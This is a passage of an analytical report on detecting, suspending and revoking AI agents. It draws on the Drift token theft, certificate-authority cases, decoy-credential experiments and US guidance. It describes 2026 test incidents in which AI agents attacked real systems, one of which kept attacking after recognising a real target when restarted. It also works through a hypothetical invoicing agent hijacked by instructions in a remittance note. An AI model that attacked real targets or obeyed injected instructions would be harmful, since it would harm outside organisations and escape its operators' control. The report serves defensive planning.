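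5. **Stop accepting the old algorithm.** An attacker can still use it against any client that hasn't done this.

Fernandez tested ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum signature algorithm, on a laptop, and each signature took at most 130 microseconds to compute. At that speed, the laptop could sign a million records in just over two minutes. The size of the signatures is more of a problem. Each one took up 3,293 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, the algorithm ACP otherwise uses. NANDA limits an index record to 120 bytes, so a single ML-DSA-65 signature would be about 27 times the limit for the whole record.

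The registry could protect the dates of all earlier log entries without signing each one again. While the old algorithm was still trustworthy, the operator and witnesses could use the new algorithm to sign the single value that covers the whole log. This would work as long as the method for calculating fingerprints remained sound. New signatures would not keep encrypted data secret, so if the weakness also affected encryption, anyone who had copied Sello's encrypted receipts from the public log might eventually read them.

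The slowest part would be getting thousands of separate owners to act. Three weeks after Heartbleed, most owners hadn't replaced their vulnerable certificates, even though they only had to request another of the same kind. Some equipment can't accept new algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. It gives 2031 as the deadline for replacing signatures on the US government's most important systems, whereas Otto reports a 2030 deadline for the whole federal transition. A registry would similarly have to set a deadline and cut off honest agents that missed it.

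Until then, agents could sign with both algorithms, which ACP already allows. Under its transition rule, both signatures must be valid if a document has both, but Ed25519 alone is enough if the ML-DSA-65 signature is missing. An attacker who could forge Ed25519 signatures could therefore leave the other one out, so the second signature protects customers only once their software requires it.

Requiring both signatures would also protect against flaws in the new algorithm, because an attacker would have to defeat both algorithms to forge a document. In separate research published days before the joint announcement, Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA. It reported no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run.

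## How long a cut-off takes from first misuse to last effect

DigiNotar's forged Google certificate stayed valid for 41 days after the company detected the break-in, because DigiNotar didn't know the certificate existed. Designers of new registries mostly promise to spread revocations faster, which would have made no difference in this case. NANDA's sub-second revocation time is measured from the moment an issuer revokes a credential, so it excludes the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do.

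In the best-documented recent incidents, misuse went unnoticed for days or months, and cutting off access usually took less than a day once someone had decided to do it. Fast propagation is still useful when a monitoring system catches a theft as it happens, because a thief can copy everything valuable within a few minutes, and a gateway that receives the revocation five minutes later is too late to stop it.

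### The Drift compromise of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, also connects it to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for those systems, much as the invoicing agent holds tokens for its customers' accounting systems. In August 2025, someone who had stolen Drift's tokens used them to copy data from many companies. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

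| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion at Salesloft begins |
| 8 August | First known misuse of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 9 August | The thief uses Drift's email tokens to read some Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | The thief copies Cloudflare's support cases |
| 18 August | Last known misuse of the Salesforce tokens |
| 20 August | Salesloft announces a security issue, and it and Salesforce revoke those tokens |
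| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google announces that it has revoked the email tokens |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), gives the dates of the misuse. The date the intrusion began comes from a later investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, which Salesloft summarised on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Salesloft's first notice there, which begins "Today, we detected a security issue", is undated, but Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, dates it to 20 August.

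Twelve days passed between the first known misuse and the revocation, and the intruder had been inside Salesloft's systems for about five months. Salesloft did not explain in the notice how it had detected the problem or how long it took to decide what to do, but the revocation seems to have followed on the same day. The last known theft from Salesforce was two days earlier, so even an instant revocation on 20 August would not have prevented any of the known thefts there.

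Salesforce also removed Drift from AppExchange, its marketplace for add-ons and the closest equivalent to a discovery registry in this case. Larsen and colleagues mention the removal alongside the revocation but don't say when it happened. Like any delisting, the removal kept out new customers but did not affect the stolen tokens.

### Three minutes to copy the data, six days to hear about it

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually precise timeline of the data theft from its Salesforce account. The thief logged in at 22:14 on 12 August and explored the account during parts of the next two days. After a break of nearly 48 hours, the thief returned to count the support cases. The main export started at 11:11:56 on 17 August and took 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

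Somebody had to notice the thief within about four and a half days of the first login to prevent that export. Cloudflare didn't know about the thief until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, six days after the export.

Salesloft later published the network addresses that all genuine Drift traffic should come from, and advised treating a successful connection from any other address as suspect. If Cloudflare's Salesforce account had accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses, it would have refused the thief's first login without anyone having to detect the theft. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions. They wouldn't help against a hijacked agent, because its requests come from the usual addresses.

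The events after 20 August are the strongest evidence for sending notices faster. Salesloft's first notice asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce "out of an abundance of caution" and didn't mention stolen data. Cloudflare says it had no reason to think the notice concerned it. For another three days it didn't know that it should search the copied support cases for secrets. It eventually found 104 of its own API tokens (keys that let software use a service) in them and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens, but a thief looking for credentials would have had several days to use them first. A direct warning on 20 August that explained what the thief might have taken would have halved the delay.

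Reconnecting Drift so soon was also risky, because an intruder who can still reach the place where an agent stores its tokens can copy the new ones too. Drift received new Salesforce tokens 16 days before Salesloft took it offline to secure it, though Salesloft reported no sign of continuing malicious activity.

### Revoking too little, then too much

The first revocation covered only Drift's connection to Salesforce, and Salesloft told customers who didn't use that connection that they weren't affected. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email. Google revoked them 19 days after the thief had used them and eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. The eight-day delay occurred because nobody had yet worked out that the email tokens needed revoking, not because the revocation was slow to propagate.

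Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves. Salesloft could not revoke those keys, so it asked each customer to revoke them at each outside service. It was still asking customers to do this when it announced that Drift would go offline.

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) uses the breach to argue for IPSIE, a shared identity-security standard for business software. Okta sells login services, so it has an interest in making this argument. A shared way to revoke access across services might well have spared customers some of this work, but someone would still have needed to know which access to revoke.

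Also on 28 August, Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's integrations, including those that had nothing to do with Drift. According to Salesloft's log of the outage, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), there was no evidence of malicious activity in them. The caution was understandable after the discovery about the email tokens, but customers' records stopped synchronising for ten days, until Salesforce restored the main connection on 7 September. Salesloft's staff then had to help each customer reconcile its data before switching the connection back on.

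The effects may have lasted much longer. Larsen and colleagues saw the thief searching the copied data for passwords and access keys, and concluded that credentials were the main target. BeyondMachines' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight application tokens after data theft campaign targeting customer Instances* attributes a second wave of thefts, through apps from the software company Gainsight, to the Drift breach. Salesforce removed those apps from its marketplace on 19 November. If that attribution is right, the breach was still doing damage about three months after Drift's Salesforce tokens were revoked.

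### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents took harmful actions against real people or systems during security tests. The testers controlled the machines the agents ran on, so they could stop the agents without revoking anything. Even so, noticing the harmful actions took far longer than stopping the agents.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes activity that ran for about three days, from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every test run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring, and the institute acknowledges that a system built to watch the test live could have caught the problem sooner.

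Anthropic took much longer to notice its incidents. It started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar one on 21 July. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July, the earliest from April. It had been able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

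In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January but was found only in August. Each run in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An hour-long response like the institute's could have cut most of them short if someone had been watching, but the runs ended months before anyone discovered the incidents.

In two of these incidents, something other than the testers limited the activity. In one, PyPI's automatic defences removed a malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. In the other, the model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic later restarted that model from various points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so operators can't rely on an agent to stop itself.

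Published incidents may be a poor guide to typical delays. Companies rarely publish reports about misuse they stopped in a minute, which makes detection look slower than it is. But they also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, which makes detection look faster. Anthropic's fourth incident, for example, went unnoticed for about seven months. It's hard to know which bias is larger.

### What automatic revocation gains and costs

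Leaving a decoy credential where an intruder is likely to find it can shorten the time it takes both to detect misuse and to decide how to respond. Honest users should have no reason to try the decoy, so a gateway can cut off anyone who does without waiting for a person to decide.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports tests of this on AI agents in a small lab. In one test on 14 November 2026, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent had access to a mock records service. A page that had leaked a real key now served a decoy. Three of the attackers tried the decoy, and the gateway revoked their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving it. The gateway refused all 58 of their later requests, and the other agents kept their access.

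Trying the decoy took the agents most of those seconds, and the revocation itself was much faster. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacker logged in to a fake service, which raised an alert. The gateway refused the attacker's next request at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, even though the attacker held a valid token. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The test was run only once, but an earlier version of the gateway took a similar 266 milliseconds.

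If a decoy caught the invoicing agent in 59 seconds, the agent would have made 590 requests by then, rather than the 18,000 it makes in the half-hour its customers take to notice and decide.

Automatic revocation can cut off the wrong agent. In another of the November tests, with a different model, the legitimate agent fetched the page with the decoy key, used it instead of the correct key in its instructions, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore considers the use of a decoy strong but not conclusive evidence, and recommends a narrow, reversible response. In these tests the gateway cut agents off for 15 minutes. A mistaken cut-off of that length would block 9,000 legitimate requests from the invoicing agent.

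Whether this is worth it depends on how often the alerts are right. Suppose staff need ten minutes to review an alert. If the gateway suspends the invoicing agent during the review, it blocks 6,000 malicious requests when the alert is right and delays 6,000 honest ones when it is wrong. If a malicious request does *h* times as much harm as a delay to an honest one, and *p* is the chance that the alert is right, suspending first is better when

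*p* × *h* > 1 − *p*

With *h* = 10, suspending first is better whenever more than one alert in 11 is correct. For changes of bank details, *h* is probably far above 10, so the gateway should suspend first even if most of its alerts are false. When the agent only asks whether an invoice has been paid, *h* may be close to 1, and waiting for a person makes more sense.

The experiment provides weaker evidence that decoys prevent theft. In a larger comparison of 60 sessions with a small model, the agent exported the protected records in all 20 sessions with the real leak and in none of the 40 where Ghifiardi had closed it. Half of those 40 sessions also had a decoy, which led to a revocation in 19 of the 20 but could not reduce exports that were already at zero. Placement also matters, since in an earlier trial an agent ignored decoys placed elsewhere on the service and went directly to the real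 leak.

A decoy key would probably not catch a hijacked invoicing agent, because the agent already has valid tokens. Its customers would need a different decoy, such as dummy invoices. If the agent followed an instruction in a remittance note to change the bank details on every open invoice, it would eventually try to change a dummy one. An agent that hasn't been hijacked might still read a dummy invoice, so the gateway should react only to an attempted change.

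If the agent works through *n* real invoices and *d* dummies in random order, it will change an average of *n* / (*d* + 1) real ones before it reaches a dummy. With 200 real invoices, one dummy would limit the damage to an average of 100 changes, and nine dummies would limit it to 20. At 10 requests a second, the agent would make 20 changes in two seconds, so sub-second revocation would be useful.

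### How fast organisations say they can act

Most organisations don't seem to know how long a cut-off would take. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit and security workers, polled more than 3,400 of them on how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of those polled, 56% said they didn't know and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Among European respondents, 59% didn't know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour.

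Only 12% of respondents told ISACA that their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. So at least 20% expect to halt a system within an hour without having such a process. Some may be right, but they are mostly guessing. The poll asked about AI systems in general, and a company might be able to switch off its own chatbot in minutes without knowing which tokens an outside supplier's agent holds.

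A second survey suggests longer times. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reports that 58% of respondents said detection and response take five hours or longer. In five hours, the invoicing agent would make 180,000 requests. The figure of 58% appears to come from the Alliance's 2026 survey report, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, which Zenity commissioned. Zenity sells security software for AI agents, so it benefits if companies believe they respond too slowly.

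Both surveys record what people believe about their organisations. Neither timed an actual cut-off.

### Two timelines for the invoicing agent

The timelines below use measured or reported figures where they exist. In the well-prepared case, each customer's gateway detects the misuse itself, suspends the agent automatically and pushes the revocation to the customer's other systems. In the poorly prepared case, customers depend on the supplier to notice the misuse and tell them, and their systems accept tokens until the tokens expire.

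| Stage | Well prepared | Basis | Poorly prepared | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 59 seconds | Measured: slowest of Ghifiardi's three revocations | 12 days | Reported: Drift, from first known misuse to revocation |
| Telling the customer | 0 | Assumed: the customer's own gateway raises the alert | 3 days | Reported: Cloudflare |
| Decision | 1 second | Assumed: automatic suspension | 5 hours | Assumed |
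| Publication, propagation and enforcement | 40 seconds | Measured: upper end of the usual range for SharePoint and Teams | 90 minutes | Known limit for an ordinary Microsoft token |
| **Total until refusal** | **100 seconds** | Calculated | **15 days, 6.5 hours** | Calculated |
| **Requests by then** | **1,000** | Calculated | **13.2 million** | Calculated |
| Last effect after refusal | None | Assumed: the customer cancels queued payments | About 3 months later | Reported: BeyondMachines, on Drift |

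If revocations spread instantly in the poorly prepared case, the agent would make 54,000 fewer requests, a reduction of about 0.4%. In the well-prepared case, instant revocation would prevent 400 of the 1,000 requests, or 40%. So registry designers are right about customers who already detect misuse automatically, but there are probably few such customers.

If the poorly prepared customers installed the same automatic detection and suspension but kept their 90-minute tokens, the agent would make 54,600 requests, almost all of them during propagation. With their biggest problem solved, these customers would then have good reason to want faster revocation.

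The figures for the well-prepared case are optimistic. Ghifiardi's agents ran on small models and attacked a single mock service, and a more careful attacker might never touch the bait. The 40-second figure comes from a few trials with user accounts at Microsoft's services, so an accounting system from another company could take longer. A notice may also fail to reach some gateways, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

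Counting requests at a steady rate also hides how uneven the harm can be over time. The thief who stole Cloudflare's support cases did little for most of five days, then exported them in 202 seconds. If monitoring had flagged the export after 59 seconds, the well-prepared response would have stopped it about halfway through, and sub-second propagation would have stopped it after about 30% of the export time. If gateways had rechecked tokens only every five minutes, the thief could easily have finished before the revocation took effect.

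## Who can revoke an agent, and who can stop a wrongful revocation

The well-prepared customers stopped the invoicing agent in 100 seconds because each controlled its own gateway and needed nobody's permission. But each suspension protected only the customer that made it. Nobody can currently cut off a listed agent everywhere, and it isn't obvious that anybody should be able to. A universal switch would protect customers who are slow to act, but it would also give a dishonest competitor, a government or a thief a single target. Most of the switch's benefit would come from fast, temporary suspension, which is much safer to centralise than permanent revocation.

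### What each party can switch off

| Who acts | What they can do | Effect on the agent's 10 requests a second | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier that owns the agent | Stop the program and replace its keys | Stops them, unless a thief has copied the tokens | Customers with work in progress |
| A credential issuer, such as the auditor | Revoke the agent's certification | Stops them at gateways that check it | Few others, if it revokes one credential |
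| A registry operator | Delist the agent | None | People looking for a supplier |
| A domain registrar | Suspend the supplier's domain | None directly | Everyone who uses the supplier's website or email |
| A hosting provider | Close the supplier's account | Stops them until the supplier moves elsewhere | Anything else on the account |
| A model provider | Refuse the supplier's requests to the language model | Stops those that need the model | The supplier's other agents on that account |
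| A customer | Refuse the agent's token | Stops those sent to that customer | Nobody |
| A government | Order any of the others to act | Depends on whom it orders | Possibly every agent on the same service |

Hosting and model providers come closest to being able to shut the agent down completely, because either can stop it alone for all its customers. The model provider might notice a hijack first, since the poisoned remittance note passes through its systems. But neither provider can stop a thief from using copied tokens or recall work the agent has already queued.

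Domain registrars have less effect on a running agent, but since April 2024 their contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, have required them to act promptly on actionable evidence of abuse. The duty covers domains used for malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (redirecting people to fake sites), or spam that delivers any of these. An imitation of the invoicing agent on a lookalike domain would probably count as phishing, but a hijacked agent on the supplier's genuine domain probably wouldn't. ICANN also advises registrars to consider collateral damage when an attacker has compromised an honest owner's domain.

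Suspending the domain would be a poor response to the hijack anyway. The supplier would lose its website and email, including the address it would use to warn customers, while the agent kept sending requests from a machine that doesn't need the domain. If the abuse report was false, the supplier would lose both for no reason. ICANN's contracts require registrars to keep records of abuse reports and how they responded, but don't set out an appeal for owners whose domains are suspended by mistake.

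### The case for one body that can act everywhere

Suppose the supplier has 100 customers. After a hijack, each must hear about it, decide what to do and act. If each has a 95% chance of doing so within an hour, the chance that all 100 do is about 0.6% (0.95 to the power of 100), and on average five will still be accepting the agent's requests. Those five are probably small firms without security staff, which can least afford to lose a payment.

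A central body could revoke an agent once on everyone's behalf. It could also combine reports that mean little on their own. An unexpected change of bank details at one customer looks like a clerical error, but 40 such changes at different customers in one morning do not.

The Drift breach supports this argument. Central revocation protected even customers who hadn't noticed anything, but customers who managed their own keys had to act themselves.

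A body of this kind would still depend on gateways to enforce its decisions. It could publish a suspension within a second, but a gateway that didn't check its list would keep accepting the agent. Supporters would therefore need contracts or laws that require gateways to check the list, and a rule for what gateways do when it is unavailable.

### The case for spreading the power out

Opponents of a universal switch worry that it could be abused or used in error. Its operator could cut off agents for political or commercial reasons, or because of a false report. A government could order the operator to cut off an agent and forbid it to explain why. An attacker who broke into the switch could disable every agent on its list, which would do far more damage than most hijacks.

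Spreading out the power to revoke doesn't make wrongful cut-offs rarer on average. Suppose a supplier has 100 customers, and any decision-maker has a one in ten chance of believing a competitor's false report about it. If one body decides for all the customers, the supplier has a 10% chance of losing all of them. If each customer decides separately, the supplier loses about ten. The average loss is ten customers in both cases.

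The difference is in the worst outcome. Losing ten customers for a week would be painful, but losing all 100 could close the business, and separate decisions make the chance of that negligible. They also make it very unlikely that every customer will escape a real hijack.

So a central body does better on average only if it judges reports better, or acts on them faster, than a typical customer. It probably could, since it would have full-time investigators and see everyone's reports. But it would also face more skilful liars, because a competitor would have to fool only one organisation.

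### One hijack and one false report

In the first run, a remittance note hijacks the invoicing agent and one customer notices after 20 minutes. In the second run, the agent is honest, but a competitor submits forged logs that appear to show fraud. The central body takes ten minutes to suspend the agent, and gateways recheck the body's list every five minutes. A proper review of the evidence takes a day. If customers decide for themselves whether to suspend the agent, the one that noticed the hijack acts at once and the others take two hours on average. In the second run, one customer in ten believes the forged logs and suspends the agent for a day.

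| Who can suspend the agent | Hijack: malicious requests after the first customer notices | False report: honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer separately | About 71,000 | About 86,000 |
| One body, until it finishes its review | Up to 9,000 | 864,000 if it believes the forgery |
| One body, for an hour unless a second reviewer extends it | Up to 9,000 if the reviewer extends it | 36,000 if it believes the forgery |

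The one-hour suspension does best overall. It stops the hijack as quickly as the open-ended one, and a false report does only about 4% as much damage. Its weakness is that a second reviewer has to find enough evidence within the hour. If that reviewer is asleep, the suspension lapses and the hijacked agent goes back to making 36,000 requests an hour.

The competitor could also send a new false report every hour, so the body would have to require new evidence for each further suspension and give less weight to reports from anyone whose earlier reports were wrong.

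These results depend heavily on how quickly customers act. If the other 99 acted within ten minutes on average, the agent would make only about 6,000 more requests, and the central body would add little. A universal switch is most useful where customers are badly prepared, which currently seems to be the case in most places.

### NANDA's federation of registries

NANDA's designers chose to spread the power out. Raskar and colleagues describe their index as a quilt of registries that companies, governments and other groups run, and they don't expect NANDA to authenticate or govern every agent. How far NANDA's own power reaches depends on how an agent is listed:

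- **A native name, such as @agentx.** NANDA holds the agent's record directly, so removing it hides the agent from people who search the index.
- **A company's agent store, such as @company.** NANDA only points to the store. It could remove the pointer and hide every agent in the store, but it couldn't hide just one.
- **A named agent within a store, such as @company:shop.** NANDA could hide this one agent, although customers could still find it through the store.

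Raskar and colleagues concede that NANDA will have poorer information about agents that companies control closely. For those agents, NANDA's operator would often have to rely on the store to investigate a complaint, even if the store earned money from the agent.

The power to issue and revoke credentials is also divided among issuers in separate trust zones, each for a particular field. Zones can recognise each other by signing each other's credentials. If a finance zone stopped recognising the auditor that certified the invoicing agent, customers in other zones could still accept that auditor's certifications. This would protect an honest auditor from one hostile zone, but could also keep a careless one in business.

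In the hijack, NANDA would therefore leave most of the work to the supplier, the auditor and the customers. The federation protects better against the false report, because the competitor would have to persuade several organisations, and if one registry removed the supplier, another could still list it. But if most customers used a single registry and that registry accepted the forgery, the supplier would have no established way to challenge it, because Raskar and colleagues leave dispute resolution to future work. They call for a public, append-only log so that people can assign blame when agents misbehave across borders. The log should also record who removed an agent and why.

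### OpenAgenet's votes on suspension and revocation

*OpenAgenet* gives more power to a central governance body. The body authorises the nodes that run the network, including registrars that register agents, discovery nodes that answer searches, and credential issuers. Each decision goes through a proposal, a vote and an execution step, and the result is recorded on a public blockchain. The body can suspend, resume or revoke a node. It can also narrow the fields in which a node may work, a milder penalty than suspension.

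The design treats suspension and revocation as separate acts. A suspended node can still respond to status queries and take part in an audit, but it can't submit anything new. Before the node resumes, the network checks its identity and the scope of its authority again. Requests that the network rejected during the suspension aren't resent automatically, so callers have to decide whether to resend them. After a revocation, the reason, the time and the operator responsible should stay on record, and the network can keep earlier entries if other evidence supports them.

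To avoid revoking nodes by accident, other parts of the network must treat a node's status as unknown if the service that reads the blockchain fails. They must then refuse high-risk new actions, but must not mark the node as revoked without evidence of an actual revocation.

The public record contains no sign of a disputed case. On 4 June 2026 the body revoked five old nodes, each less than an hour after authorising it. About two hours later it suspended five others and resumed each within 30 seconds. These were almost certainly tests, since 30 seconds is too short to weigh evidence. By 12 September the list showed no further suspensions or revocations. The list gives the time, node and action, but not the reasons the design calls for. *OpenAgenet*'s rules for governing nodes also don't identify the voters, state how many must agree or set out an appeal process.

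All these votes concern nodes, so they are poorly suited to stopping a single hijacked agent. If the body suspended the registrar that had registered the invoicing agent, discovery nodes would have to stop treating that registrar's other agents as normal search results until someone confirmed their status. Suspending the agent itself is more precise. A discovery node then has to leave that agent out of its results or clearly mark it, however well it matches the search.

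Because agents are linked to their registrars, the competitor could also accuse the supplier's registrar instead of the supplier. A successful false report would make hundreds of honest agents harder to find, and their owners might have no part in the case. Coordination between several root platforms is still future work, so these agents couldn't rely on a second root platform to keep them visible.

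### What DigiCert and Entrust show about deadlines

Certificate authorities have long worked under strict revocation deadlines. The CA/Browser Forum's rules give an authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate if someone else has obtained the certificate's private key or if the proof that the customer controls the domain is unreliable. The limit for most other problems is five days. The rules make no exception when revocation would seriously disrupt a customer.

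In July 2024 DigiCert discovered that one of its checks on domain control had been leaving out a required underscore since 2019. This made the proof of control unreliable under the rules, so DigiCert told 6,807 customers, who had done nothing wrong, to replace 83,267 certificates within a day. Alegeus, a healthcare payments company, obtained a temporary order from a federal court in Utah that stopped DigiCert from revoking its certificates. DigiCert gave other customers in exceptional circumstances until 3 August.

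The case shows that an appeal can succeed within a day, at least for a company with lawyers ready to go to court. But the order bound only DigiCert. Browser makers could still have rejected the certificates, just as a customer's gateway could refuse the invoicing agent even after a court had ordered the auditor not to revoke the agent's certification.

Entrust, another certificate authority, got into trouble for being too slow to revoke certificates it had issued incorrectly. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust's new certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla soon announced a similar step for Firefox.

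Google gave more than four months' notice. Chrome kept accepting certificates that had entered public logs before the November cut-off, so Entrust's customers could use them until they expired and then buy from someone else. Relying on log times also prevented backdating, as with Sello's receipts. No court or outside body approved Google's decision, but it did little harm to people who had no part in Entrust's mistakes.

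Deadlines are useful because issuers have a financial reason to delay revoking their customers' credentials. But a theft in progress and an old clerical error shouldn't have the same deadline. For agents, evidence of active harm should lead to immediate suspension. A fault in the issuer's paperwork should lead to a notice, time to replace the credential, and then revocation. Entrust's long notice period would be unsuitable for a stolen issuing key, as the DigiNotar case showed.

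### What a government order does to an agent

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October Lawfare analysis, covers the order as part of a wider system of government control over model releases.

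An order like this can stop a great many agents without naming any of them. If the invoicing agent had depended on one of the two models, its next call to that model would have failed. At its usual rate, it would have missed about 16.4 million requests over the 19 days. Its listing, certification and access tokens would all have remained valid, so its customers would have seen an agent in good standing that had stopped responding.

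If the supplier's software could switch to another model, the agent might have kept working under the same name and certification. Perhaps nobody would have tested whether the new model was more likely to obey instructions hidden in a remittance note. Surapani and colleagues include a change of model among the events that should lead to revocation, so the auditor could reasonably suspend the certification until it had tested the software with the new model. That would be hard on the supplier, which would have changed models only because of the order.

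When the original model returned, agents whose tokens were still valid could restart immediately, including any that an attacker had hijacked before the order, if the poisoned text was still in their memory. Withdrawing a model therefore pauses agents without revoking anything. It also has much less effect on suppliers that run models with downloadable weights on their own machines, because a government would have to find each copy.

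Governments could also order a registry to delist an agent or an issuer to revoke its credentials. In a federation like NANDA's, one country's order would mainly affect registries and issuers within that country's reach. If a single body could revoke any agent everywhere, the same order would cut the agent off worldwide, and the country where that body was based would clearly be tempted to issue such orders. This is probably the strongest argument against creating such a body, because careful staff and good security don't protect against a lawful order.

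### Whom the US guidance tells to act

So far, US agencies have mostly asked the organisations that run AI agents to stop those that act outside their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence" agents, the US government's current term for advanced AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that it may also apply to those that deploy them. According to Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), it is especially meant for those working with unreleased models or reduced safeguards. The stated audience doesn't include registries, credential issuers or the services that agents use.

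These organisations should limit what an agent can reach, plan responses to particular scenarios, build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and run drills. After an incident, they should check that the agent is contained before restarting it, coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want company executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

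A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This would include the invoicing agent deciding by itself to change bank details, and NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The definition leaves out an important case, in which the agent makes the same changes because a remittance note contains instructions to do so. The agencies would treat those actions as instructed, and ordinary cybersecurity procedures would apply. The distinction is reasonable for researchers studying why an agent misbehaved, but customers can't be expected to make it in the first ten minutes.

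In a December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit. The agencies do tell organisations to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, but a customer who uses it still has to wait for somebody else to stop the agent.

The FBI's advice is more useful to those customers. Mboizi (2026) reports in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* that the agency's 90-day Countershift campaign urges security teams to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. For the invoicing agent, each customer would name someone who may suspend it without first asking the finance director, and a deputy for weekends.

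### Safeguards against wrongful revocation

**Several signatures.** Requiring more than one person to approve a revocation protects against a dishonest insider or a stolen key, but it can also slow down an urgent response. Suppose a registry has five officers, each with a 70% chance of being available within ten minutes and a 2% chance of losing a key to a thief in a given year. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows:

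| Approval needed | Chance that enough officers are available | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One particular officer | 70% | 2% |
| Any one of the five | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Any three of the five | 84% | 0.008% |

Any one officer should be able to suspend an agent for an hour, but permanent revocation should require signatures from three of the five. A thief with one officer's key could still suspend agents, but the other officers could reverse the suspensions. Any three officers are more likely to be available than one particular officer, so the registry would lose little by requiring three signatures. The protection is much weaker if all five officers use the same software or live in the same country, since one bug or court order could then affect them all.

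**Notice and reasons.** A warning before suspension would give a malicious operator time to steal more. The registry should therefore give notice when it suspends an agent, well before any permanent revocation. It should tell the operator what the agent is accused of doing, when, and on what kind of evidence. The supplier could then compare the competitor's forged logs with its own records. With only a "deleted" status, like the MCP Registry's, the supplier would not know what accusation to answer. The registry may have to keep a few details secret, such as the identity of the customer who complained, but it can usually describe the alleged conduct.

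Someone other than the person who ordered the suspension should decide the appeal by a set deadline. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the suspension should lapse unless there is evidence of continuing harm. Otherwise, every temporary suspension at an understaffed registry could become permanent because nobody reviewed the appeal.

Winning the appeal doesn't undo every effect of the suspension. Notice of the restoration has to reach the same caches, catalogues and gateways as the suspension did, and any of them can fail to receive it. The receipts that Liu and colleagues want from every gateway after a revocation would be just as useful after a restoration, since they would show the supplier which customers were still refusing its agent. Some customers might refuse it even after learning of the restoration, because a registry can't make anyone do business with an agent.

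A public log makes a pattern of wrongful revocations hard to hide, though it can't stop one. If a registry repeatedly suspended the rivals of one large company, outsiders could see it. *OpenAgenet* links its governance events by fingerprint, as ACP does with its ledger entries, so outsiders could also spot a missing or altered entry. A government might forbid a registry to publish its reasons, but an entry without a reason would still show that something had happened.

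The log could also damage an honest supplier, because a search for its name might turn up the competitor's accusation for years. Deleting the entry would defeat the purpose of the log. The registry should instead attach the appeal's result to the original entry, so that nobody who copies the suspension can leave out the reversal by accident.
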